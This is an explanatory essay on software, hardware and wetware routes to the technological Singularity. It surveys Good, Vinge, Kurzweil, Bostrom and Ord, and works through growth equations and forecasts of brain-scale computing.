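# Software, hardware and wetware as routes to the technological Singularity

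## What is the Singularity, and what are the three routes to it?

The technological Singularity is a hypothesised point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes technological progress too fast for people to follow or predict. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers developed the idea over the second half of the twentieth century. They disagreed about what would start it, and people still do. Some expect it to start with software, through AI programs that help to build better AI programs. Some expect it to start with hardware, meaning ever faster, cheaper and more numerous computer chips. Others expect it to start with wetware, a half-joking word for living brains, which people might enhance, connect to machines or copy.

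Behind all of these lies one suspicion. If technology can produce intelligence, then a better product will also be a better producer.

### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good turned the suspicion into an argument. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The version that later writers quote came six years afterwards, from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In steps, it goes like this:

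1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

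Step 3 is reasonable. If people managed to build the first such machine, and it is a far better engineer than they are, it should be able to design a better machine than the one they built. Step 4 needs more than Good supplied, because the definition doesn't specify how much better each new machine will be. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, and each later gain is half the previous one (5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on). The machines would keep improving forever, but none would ever be as much as 22 per cent better than the first, so there would be no explosion.

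The definition is also stricter than the loop requires. A machine that surpassed people at designing machines would be enough, even if it were bad at other tasks, such as writing poetry.

Good's reasoning can also be applied to people. In 2014 Katja Grace ran an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, one of the group's weekly posts, a participant rewrote Good's paragraph to say that an ultraintelligent person could produce better people, who could produce better people still, and so on. Another participant objected that an ultraintelligent wasp might far outdo ordinary wasps at everything wasps do and still be unable to build a simple computer, let alone a mind greater than its own. This objection is stronger against the human version than against Good's. An ultraintelligent machine could exist only if somebody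 had already designed one, but an ultraintelligent person might be born by chance, without anyone knowing how to produce another.

I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. He also expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, a prediction that has proved much more accurate than the date.

### Vinge, Kurzweil and the limits of prediction

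Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, built on Good's runaway in *Technological Singularity*. Vinge (1993) argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, "our old models must be discarded". He compared humans with other animals, which adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Minds that could run such trials at far higher speeds would stand to us roughly as we stand to other animals, so we would be as poorly placed to forecast their future as animals are to forecast human history.

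Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running very fast. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind of a different quality, and Vinge doubted that speed alone could produce it, since a dog's mind run fast enough to live a thousand years might never reach one human insight. The claim that prediction fails depends heavily on the strong kind, because a fast humanlike mind would do something like what human researchers would have done, only sooner.

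Vinge called this event "the Singularity" and noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word earlier, in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased in 1958. Vinge thought von Neumann was referring to ordinary technical progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect essential to the Singularity. Without it, he argued, the world would get only a glut of technical riches. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now about four years away.

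The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "Singularity" for a different claim. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which each stage supplies the tools for the next and so speeds it up. When one method of making progress runs out, another takes over, so progress keeps accelerating. His Singularity is the period when the curve of progress looks vertical to people living through it, though growth rates stay finite. Kurzweil accepts that unenhanced humans could not keep up, but he argues that people can already think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about what comes after, and that they would grow smarter as they merged with their machines.

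### Three claims that do not imply one another

By 2007 these ideas had become conflated, which annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In an essay that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he sorted Singularity thinking into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder "strong" claim.

- **Accelerating Change** (Kurzweil). Core: technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Strong: the change follows smooth curves, from which one can predict with fair precision when new technologies, AI included, will arrive.
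- **Event Horizon** (Vinge). Core: technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from anything before it. Strong: that future is absolutely unpredictable, because one would need to be as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do.
- **Intelligence Explosion** (Good, and Yudkowsky himself). Core: minds make technology, so technology that makes better minds closes a loop. Strong: each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process runs up to minds vastly beyond the human before physical limits stop it.

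Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might predict what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Making any prediction about that period contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, and assuming that chips would keep improving at the human pace contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim.

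None of the three ideas implies the others. Technology could accelerate for a century without any superhuman minds, which is how Vinge read von Neumann. Superhuman minds could be beyond everyone's understanding even while progress slowed, if each improvement were half the size of the last, as in the example above. And an intelligence explosion could have predictable results even if its details were unpredictable. For example, a weak chess player facing Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could predict that it would win without being able to predict its moves.

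Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing from the same institute, used "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for a single chain of events. This is harmless as shorthand, but it can lead readers to mistake evidence for Accelerating Change for evidence of an intelligence explosion. A long, steady fall in the price of computation, for example, supports the first but does not yet show that any feedback loop has closed. A technology is a promising route to the Singularity, rather than merely useful, if it can close such a loop and the loop can then gain speed.

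### What each route improves

The software route improves algorithms, data and training methods while using existing computers. The hardware route improves chips, the factories that make them and the power supply that runs them. The wetware route works on biological brains, by enhancing them, linking them to machines, growing neurons as computing devices, or scanning and copying them.

Hardware progress increases compute, while software progress improves algorithmic efficiency. *Compute* is the quantity of computation available for training, running and experimenting with AI systems. Two laptops provide twice the compute of one, so they can convert twice as many home videos to another format in an hour. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute a given result takes. Someone searching for a name in a 1,000-page telephone directory page by page may have to check all 1,000 pages. Opening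 it in the middle, seeing which half must contain the name and repeating the process with that half reduces the search to about ten pages.

Futurists' own lists of paths can be fitted to these divisions, though not neatly. Vinge named four: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Kurzweil lists genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, by which he mainly means AI. Bostrom's book gives five paths.

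| What improves | Vinge | Kurzweil | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Intelligent computers | Robotics | Artificial intelligence |
| Hardware | No separate path, but the first three of his four depend on it | Nanotechnology | No separate path |
| Wetware | Interfaces; biology | Genetics | Biological enhancement; brain-computer interfaces; whole brain emulation |
| Connections between minds | Networks and their users | No separate item | Networks and organisations |

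Vinge and Bostrom both treat hardware as an input to the other routes. Vinge expected the software for a mind to be so tricky that it would arrive only after machines had become substantially more powerful than the brain, and Bostrom has noted that massive hardware can to some extent substitute for insight. But the table lists hardware as a separate route because chips could have their own feedback loop, in which better computers help to design and make better computers.

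### Bostrom's ranking

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, according to Grace's summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. He thinks some of his five paths are more likely to lead there than others, and *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a guide to the book in diagrams, gives his ranking. Artificial intelligence and whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would, can both reach full superintelligence. Biological enhancement might reach a weak form of it on its own. Brain-computer interfaces, devices that carry signals between a brain and a computer, probably will not lead to superintelligence. Networks and organisations matter mostly because better ones would speed up work on AI and emulation.

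Bostrom's main reason for preferring machines, given in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), is that the ultimate limits of information processing in machines far exceed those of a biological cortex, however enhanced. In his view, cleverer humans would not keep pace with machines, and because they would be better computer scientists, they would bring forward the day when machines overtook them. He still found it attractive to enhance people first, because more competent people would then be in charge of the transition.

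The philosopher David Pearce gives biology a larger role. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, he imagines "biohackers" who use narrow AI to debug the human genome and become more capable by doing so. This applies Good's loop to genes. Bostrom's ceiling does not refute the idea, because a route with a low ceiling could still start the process even if another route finishes it. However, software already does part of the work in this loop, which counts against Pearce's view.

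Bostrom and Vinge disagree about interfaces. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence through interfaces and networks was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom argues that implants carry serious health risks, that eyes, ears and hands are hard to beat as channels, and that the brain probably has bottlenecks elsewhere anyway. He also argues that one brain could not simply download from another, since each stores concepts in its own way. The two are partly addressing different questions, because Vinge is considering how good the human brain is as a starting point and Bostrom is considering how much an implant can add to it. Vinge himself conceded much of Bostrom's point, writing that simply putting a grid of high-bandwidth receivers into a brain "certainly won't do it".

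Some paths fit more than one row of the table. Whole brain emulation begins as wetware, with the scanning of a brain, but it also needs software to turn the scans into a working model and hardware to run it. Bostrom also expects that work on emulation would, before it succeeded, lead to AI that uses some of the brain's methods without copying any particular brain. Networks are also hard to classify, because they improve the connections between people without making the people themselves more intelligent. If AI systems join the network, most of the added intelligence may come from them, which would make the path a branch of the software route.

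### Three questions for every route

Labels matter less than mechanism, and three questions bring the mechanism out.

A better chip feeds back into further progress if it speeds up the design of the next chip, but not if it only plays films more smoothly. Without this feedback, computers could become very powerful without setting off runaway progress. Vinge described this outcome when he imagined a world without a Singularity, where hardware progress levels off because nobody can automate the design work needed to continue it.

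The routes differ in how long each round of improvement takes. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, the research group Forethought distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. It expects the shortest delays in software, where a round means training new AI models, and the longest in chip production, where a round means building new factories. A round of genetic enhancement takes even longer if the enhanced children must grow up before they can contribute.

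The outcome depends on whether each further gain is harder to find and on how long each round of improvement takes. Good's argument does not address whether gains get harder to find, and Yudkowsky's strong claim simply asserts that they do not. A quick loop whose gains halve each round gives a short burst and then a plateau. If gains never shrank but each round took twenty-five years, improvement might eventually go much further, but people would have plenty of time to follow it, so for a long while at least it would not be a Singularity.

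## What would make progress run away rather than merely continue?

### One equation, three kinds of growth

Whether each gain makes the next one easier or harder to get comes down to one number, p, in a short equation:

rate of improvement = k × A^p

Here A is the level a technology has reached, such as the amount of research an AI system can do on a given computer. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p in A^p sets how the pace changes as A rises. If p is 0, A does not affect its own rate of improvement, so there is no feedback loop. If p is between 0 and 1, doubling A raises the rate but less than doubles it. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the rate, and if p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate.

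Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year. The value of A then depends on p like this:

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The middle column shows ordinary exponential growth, with A doubling about every eight months throughout. In the left-hand column, each doubling takes about 41 per cent longer than the one before, so A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. In the right-hand column, the first doubling takes seven months, the second five and the third three and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, as it does here, is called *singular growth*.

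Any exponent above 1 has this effect. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that the singularity comes later as the exponent falls towards 1, but disappears only when the exponent reaches 1. With the starting values above, A reaches infinity after 10 years if p is 1.1 and after 100 years if p is 1.01. So an exponent above 1 doesn't guarantee dramatic change soon.

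### A singular curve that failed

Curves that reach infinity at a finite date have fitted real data before. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, by the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2009), surveys several attempts to fit such curves to world population. A 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues gave the date in its title, "Doomsday: Friday 13 November, A.D. 2026". In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in which more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. Population then grows at a rate proportional to its own square, so p equals 2. This fits most of history quite well, but population has fallen below the curve since about 1970.

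Sandberg cites the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who rejected models with the exponent p above 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. They also rejected exponents below 1, which imply that knowledge began from nothing at a definite date in the past, leaving only exactly 1. Sandberg replies that a model of a messy process needn't hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also contains singularities, and physicists take them to mark where the theory stops applying. Likewise, a singular growth curve can be accurate for a long time before something the model left out becomes dominant.

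Sandberg seems right about this, but his reply implies that forecasters can't use such a curve's good fit to the past to predict when the missing factor will start to matter. They would also have to know why p has the value it has.

### Where the exponent comes from

For AI, the usual starting point is a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how recent writers get from it to a runaway:

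1. The rate of improvement depends on the number of researchers, L, and on the level already reached, A. In Jones's model it equals δ × L^λ × A^(1−β), where δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
2. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers working in parallel make progress only twice as fast.
3. The exponent β (beta) is above 0 and allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, then by the time A has quadrupled, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth they once did.
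4. With a fixed number of human researchers, p is therefore 1 − β, which is below 1. Jones explained the steady growth of technology by the growing number of people.
5. Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of AI labour is the compute available, C, times the efficiency of the AI, A, because an AI that needs half the compute can run as twice as many copies.
6. Replacing L by C × A gives a rate of δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β). If compute stays fixed, p = 1 + λ − β.

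Closing the loop adds λ to the exponent. Research runs away if λ exceeds β, meaning the benefit of the extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the ideas.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same condition as a ratio, r = λ / β, which it calls the returns to research effort. If research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times output doubles for each doubling of effort. Once AI does the research, each doubling of output also doubles effort, so the loop speeds up if r is above 1.

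Although r and p cross 1 together, they are different numbers. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.5 but p is only 1.1, and the acceleration is much gentler. The two are easy to confuse because Ord uses r for the exponent, which is p here.

Step 5 is the most doubtful part of the derivation, since it treats more researchers as equivalent to better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, lead author of OpenAI's first GPT paper, which is hard to believe. The paper instead separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, how much research a unit of compute yields on those tasks.

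The objection is strongest while AI is still worse than the best human researchers. If each copy were already as good as Radford, more copies would surely help, and λ already accounts for their getting in one another's way. Step 5 may even be too cautious. Ord points out that the derivation describes a "labour explosion" in which AI gets cheaper to run but never cleverer. An AI that could also make its successors cleverer would have another way to speed up progress, so he regards the model as something like a lower bound. Chan and colleagues add that if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, a simple head count understates the value of gains in capability. The theory remains incomplete, though. In 2009 Sandberg complained of a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and in 2026 Ord still lists modelling one as a gap.

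Step 6 holds compute fixed, which isolates the software route. In reality, feedback loops can strengthen one another. In one of the models in Sandberg's survey, past innovation and invested capital can together produce explosive growth even when each is too weak to do so alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar result for research sectors that feed one another and for an economy that spends part of its extra output on research. Growth explodes if the combined strength of these loops overcomes diminishing returns. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a mathematical singularity within six years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) extends the point to rival organisations. If they share their improvements,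 the whole field can become self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. A route that fails the test by itself could therefore still contribute to runaway progress by strengthening another.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation with A^p, growth is at most exponential if p is 1 or less, and singular if p is even slightly more. Ord shows that this jump results from using powers of A, and that other formulas give growth that is faster than exponential but not singular.

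His test for singular growth is to add up the time A would need to reach infinity. If A improves at a rate f(A), each small step takes a time equal to the size of the step divided by f(A). Adding these times from the starting level to infinity gives the integral of 1/f(A). A reaches infinity on a definite date if this integral is finite, and never reaches it otherwise.

If A grows at a rate of A × log A, where log is the natural logarithm, its percentage growth rate keeps rising and it eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A grows so slowly that the successive doubling times add up to infinity, so A stays finite at every date. This is double-exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. If A starts at 2 and time is measured in years, it reaches about 168 after two years, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four.

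Ray Kurzweil favors double-exponential growth over growth that reaches a mathematical singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he calculates that knowledge would reach a singularity if its growth rate were proportional to any power of itself above 1. He doubts that it will, because it is "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" in a world of apparently finite matter and energy. He argues that a network of n users is worth about n × log n, since n people benefit and the value to each rises only with the logarithm of the network's size. If knowledge works like a network, it grows double-exponentially, and Kurzweil thinks the history of computing shows this pattern.

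Kurzweil also offers a second derivation, in which knowledge improves computers, computers add to knowledge, and the money spent on computing rises exponentially by itself. Sandberg finds the last assumption odd because, if better technology makes the economy richer, spending should depend on knowledge too. With any such feedback, the equation has a power above 1 and becomes singular. Kurzweil avoids the singularity in this derivation only by leaving out a feedback loop that his general theory of technology would lead one to expect.

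Even the A × log A version is sensitive to small changes. If the logarithm is raised to any power above 1, growth becomes singular, while a small tendency for ideas to get harder to find could make growth slower than exponential. Ord says this possibility would be little more than an interesting footnote if it rested on these equations alone.

### Why the rounds must get shorter

In all the equations so far, improvement is continuous, and each tiny gain takes effect at once. Real feedback loops proceed in steps, because a new AI model or factory contributes nothing until it's finished. Ord calls the time one step takes the *generation time*, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

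Suppose that every round takes three months. By any given date only a finite number of rounds have happened, and each has added a finite amount, so A is finite however large the gains are. For example, if A starts at 2 and each round squares it, then after ten rounds, or two and a half years, A is a finite number with 309 digits.

Singular growth requires the rounds of improvement to shorten fast enough that their total length stays finite. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, a thousand of them take about seven and a half years, a million take about fourteen, and the total keeps rising without limit. But if the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years.

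Ord's theorem is that growth in such a model is singular if and only if two things are true:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord names this the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can complete infinitely many steps.
- The gains add up to an unlimited total. This is the *boundlessness condition*.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date. If the second fails, A never gets past some ceiling. If both hold, infinitely many rounds happen before some date, and A passes every finite level by then.

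The two conditions don't trade off against each other, so larger gains per round can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Suppose a loop multiplies A by 2^A every round, and its generation time shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of the round. A grows extremely fast, but the loop isn't singular because its generation times add up to infinity. A second loop adds only 1/n to A in round n, but its generation time shrinks in proportion to 1/n^1.01. This loop is singular because its gains still add up to infinity, while its generation times add up to a finite total.

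In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, generation times effectively shrink towards nothing, because faster computers speed up the AI researchers who design the next computers. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely in practice. He gives examples of loops that last seconds (an AI rewriting the software tools around it), months (better ways of training a model) and decades (a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines). The loops that last seconds affect only a small part of what makes an AI capable, so they would probably run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same.

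To illustrate how soon this could matter, Chan and colleagues suppose that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If this continued indefinitely, software quality would reach infinity after about 19 months, and the twentieth doubling would take less than a day. Yet they also report that a training run can currently take three months or more. If training runs stayed that long, keeping this pace would require each new model to bring about ninety doublings at once. They use the calculation only to estimate when progress would become ten times faster, which takes about nine doublings. They accept that the equations break down in the limit, since people must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast.

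Other work supports the emphasis on round length. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the length of the development cycle limits amplification once research is fast enough. One proposed correction to the population curve removes its singularity by accounting for the finite pace of human reproduction.

If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, Ord finds it quite plausible that progress would start out exponential at the pace of human researchers, then become faster than exponential as AI takes over more of the work and generations get shorter. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth would settle into a new, much steeper exponential, provided each generation still improves A by a constant percentage. Finally, A would approach some limit and level off.

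### Fast enough without a singularity

None of this means an intelligence explosion would be safe or slow. In an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord told Rob Wiblin that he thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't set one off, but his theorem doesn't establish that, and he doesn't claim it does. The theorem rules out infinite progress in finite time unless the rounds of improvement shrink fast enough, and hardly anyone expected infinite progress. Sandberg lists it among nine meanings of "singularity" and says few people, if any, consider it plausible.

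For people trying to keep up, the speed of progress matters more than the shape of its curve. Ord imagines AI that makes research ten times faster and then never accelerates again. Each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the human pace, with many of the dangers of an explosion. The economist Robin Hanson's models, which Sandberg also surveys, are similar. In one, machines that can replace skilled workers raise economic growth at least tenfold, and the economy doubles in months rather than years. In another, economic history is a sequence of exponential eras (hunting, farming and industry) with doubling times of about 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. A farmer used to the second era would have found the third bewildering, even though growth was never on course to become infinite.

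Even linear growth could take people by surprise. Sandberg describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that machine intelligence might rise steadily from a very low level, attracting little notice, and then quickly pass from the level of a dull human to that of a brilliant one, because the range between them is narrow.

Rising growth rates are weaker evidence of a coming singularity than they appear. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after and so on, it would grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity in a finite time. Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the formula growth follows, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a coming singularity. He wants AI companies to report their generation times, which are more direct evidence.

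The choice of measure also matters. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. Some measures could even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI system's accuracy on a certain kind of task reaches 100 per cent, for example, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite. Ord puts the time horizon, a widely used measure from the research organisation METR, in much the same class. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, and it could in principle become infinite for a system that was still poor at everything outside the test.

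## Why did early futurists expect hardware to lead?

Hardware was the only one of the three routes with a long record that early futurists could plot. The price of computation had fallen for a century, while nobody had a comparable measure for software or wetware. Several of these futurists came to think that intelligence would follow once computation was cheap enough.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected hardware to lead because of thirty years of experience with robot vision. At 1 MIPS, or a million instructions a second, a program could track a white line. At 10 MIPS it could follow a patch of grey, as smart bombs do, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Some programs for finding objects in clutter already worked at 10 MIPS but took about an hour, so they lacked only speed. If AI in general improves as researchers get faster machines, a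 forecast of computing power is also a forecast of AI. Most of this evidence came from perception, though, where the task is easy to state and the difficulty lies in the amount of processing. It's much less clear that a faster machine was all researchers needed for a program that could invent better chips.

### A century of cheaper computation

In Kurzweil's account of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every 24 months and the smaller circuits ran twice as fast, so computing power quadrupled. He thought this measure too narrow, so he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, using 49 famous machines. His graph covers five technologies: electromechanical calculators like those of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, the only one of the five that Moore's law describes.

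Each technology follows an S-curve, starting slowly, rising rapidly and flattening as it nears its limits. Under the law of accelerating returns, the next technology then takes over, so computing as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Kurzweil found that growth was even faster than exponential, with computing power per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The industry took ninety years to offer its first MIPS per $1,000, and by 2001 it was adding another every day. Moravec found a similar acceleration in the growth rate in data on 150 machines.

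Independent data support the size of the rise better than its shape. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that computer performance per dollar had improved at least a trillionfold since 1900. But Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, found only about a tenfold improvement in the century before the Second World War, whereas Moravec found a thousandfold improvement between 1900 and 1940. From 1940 to 2001, Nordhaus's growth rate averages 55 per cent a year, a doubling about every 19 months. These figures suggest that progress accelerated sharply once, when electronics arrived, and they give weaker support to a law under which doubling times keep shrinking.

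Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow as the sixth computing technology. Moravec pointed out that engineers had announced the end before. In the mid-1970s, many warned that circuit details 3 micrometres wide were close to the limit, but progress then sped up. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) saw technologies on the horizon that might sustain progress for some time, but acknowledged that for those beyond it, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

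### From a price to a date

To turn the price curve into a date, a forecaster needs one more number, the computing power of a brain. Moravec started from the retina, because robot vision programs do similar work:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
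3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec checked this against Deep Blue, which had about a thirtieth of that power when it beat Garry Kasparov at chess. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the check adds little support.

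Kurzweil counted connections instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, or 200 times Moravec's figure.

The most thorough estimate came much later, in Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods. He found 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21. He put less weight on scaling up from the retina, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain, but both older estimates fall within his range.

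Kurzweil's curve has a formula:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This is double-exponential growth. Solving the formula for the year gives a date for each estimate of the brain, if one treats instructions, calculations and operations as roughly equivalent:

| Estimate of the brain | Operations a second | Year when $1,000 would buy them |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | 2013 |
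| Moravec | 10^14 | 2017 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 2020 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 2023–24 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 2026 |
| Carlsmith, probably more than enough | 10^21 | 2037 |

The low and high ends of Carlsmith's range differ by a factor of 10,000, but their dates are only thirteen years apart. So a forecaster who trusts the curve needn't know much about the brain. An error in the curve matters more, because the same range would span about 27 years if computing per dollar doubled only every two years.

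Moravec used a simpler extrapolation and predicted that brain-scale computers would cost $1,000 in the 2020s. He chose a low price because he thought nobody would waste a machine worth tens of millions of dollars on work that any human could do.

Kurzweil called hardware necessary but not sufficient, and expected people to get the software mainly by scanning brains and copying their design. He has long predicted that AI will match people by 2029, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass as human by then. He dates the Singularity to 2045, when, as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. A factor that large comes from applying the price curve to the world's total spending on computation. In *The Singularity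 Is Near*, Kurzweil put that spending at about a trillion dollars a year and rising, and concluded that machine intelligence would be billions of times more powerful than biological intelligence before 2050. He kept the 2029 and 2045 dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

Moravec separated the dates for hardware and intelligence further. In the mailing-list post *Re: Hans Moravec*, Finney (1999) recalled that Moravec had promised in 1988 that a $1,000 computer would have enough power for human-level AI by 2030, and now expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2040. The first date was for hardware and the second for intelligence, though Finney took the change for a delay in AI. Moravec's hardware date had, if anything, moved earlier.

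### Computers that design faster computers

None of this is yet a feedback loop. Solomonoff closed the loop with two equations:

- dc/dt = R × x. The community of computer scientists, c, counts both people and AI, and grows as money buys more AI. R is the rate of spending and x is the computing power that a dollar buys.
- d(ln x)/dt = A × c. The percentage rate at which x improves is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set the constant A so that the human community alone would double x every four years.

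He measured time from the moment when c and x both equal 1. R is 1 if a year's spending at the starting price would buy enough AI to match the whole human community. In that case c reaches infinity after 4.6 years. It takes 11.1 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01, so cutting the budget to a hundredth delays that point by only 17 years.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost $10,000 by 2025. Ten thousand such machines, his rough equivalent of the world's computer scientists, would then cost $100 million. If someone spent $10 million a year on them and human-level programs existed by 2025, his projection would reach infinity in about 2036. He called infinity "a bit high" and settled on a scientific community at least a hundred times as large.

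Ord gives the idea in its simplest form. Suppose that computers do all the research that doubles computer speed, and that the first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on to a singularity after four years. This needs all of the following to be true:

- A program already exists that can do every part of the research, so that no step waits for people.
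- Research speeds up exactly as much as computers do. Experiments and tests must therefore speed up too, as well as thinking.
- Each doubling takes no more research than the last, although chip makers have in fact needed ever more researchers to keep Moore's law going.
- The money needed for each doubling doesn't hold it up.
- Factories turn each design into working chips in half the time that the previous design took.
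- Physics sets no limit on speed.

A small change to these assumptions would stop the runaway. If factories need a fixed year to produce each new chip, on top of the research, the doublings take 3 years, 2 years, 1.5 years and so on, and the first ten take 14 years. Progress then settles at about one doubling a year, the rate Kurzweil thought the industry was already achieving in 2001. If instead each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, the extra speed only offsets the extra work. Every doubling then takes two years, and the artificial researchers just keep Moore's law going.

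Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, weakened a different assumption. In his model, computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, and each new piece of knowledge multiplies that speed. This gives a singularity. Adding human researchers who work at a steady pace changes only the early part of the curve. Moravec called the multiplication "surely too optimistic", since many discoveries make earlier ones obsolete. He then let speed rise only as the square of knowledge, and the singularity remained. It disappeared when speed rose in proportion to knowledge, which lowers the growth exponent p to 1.

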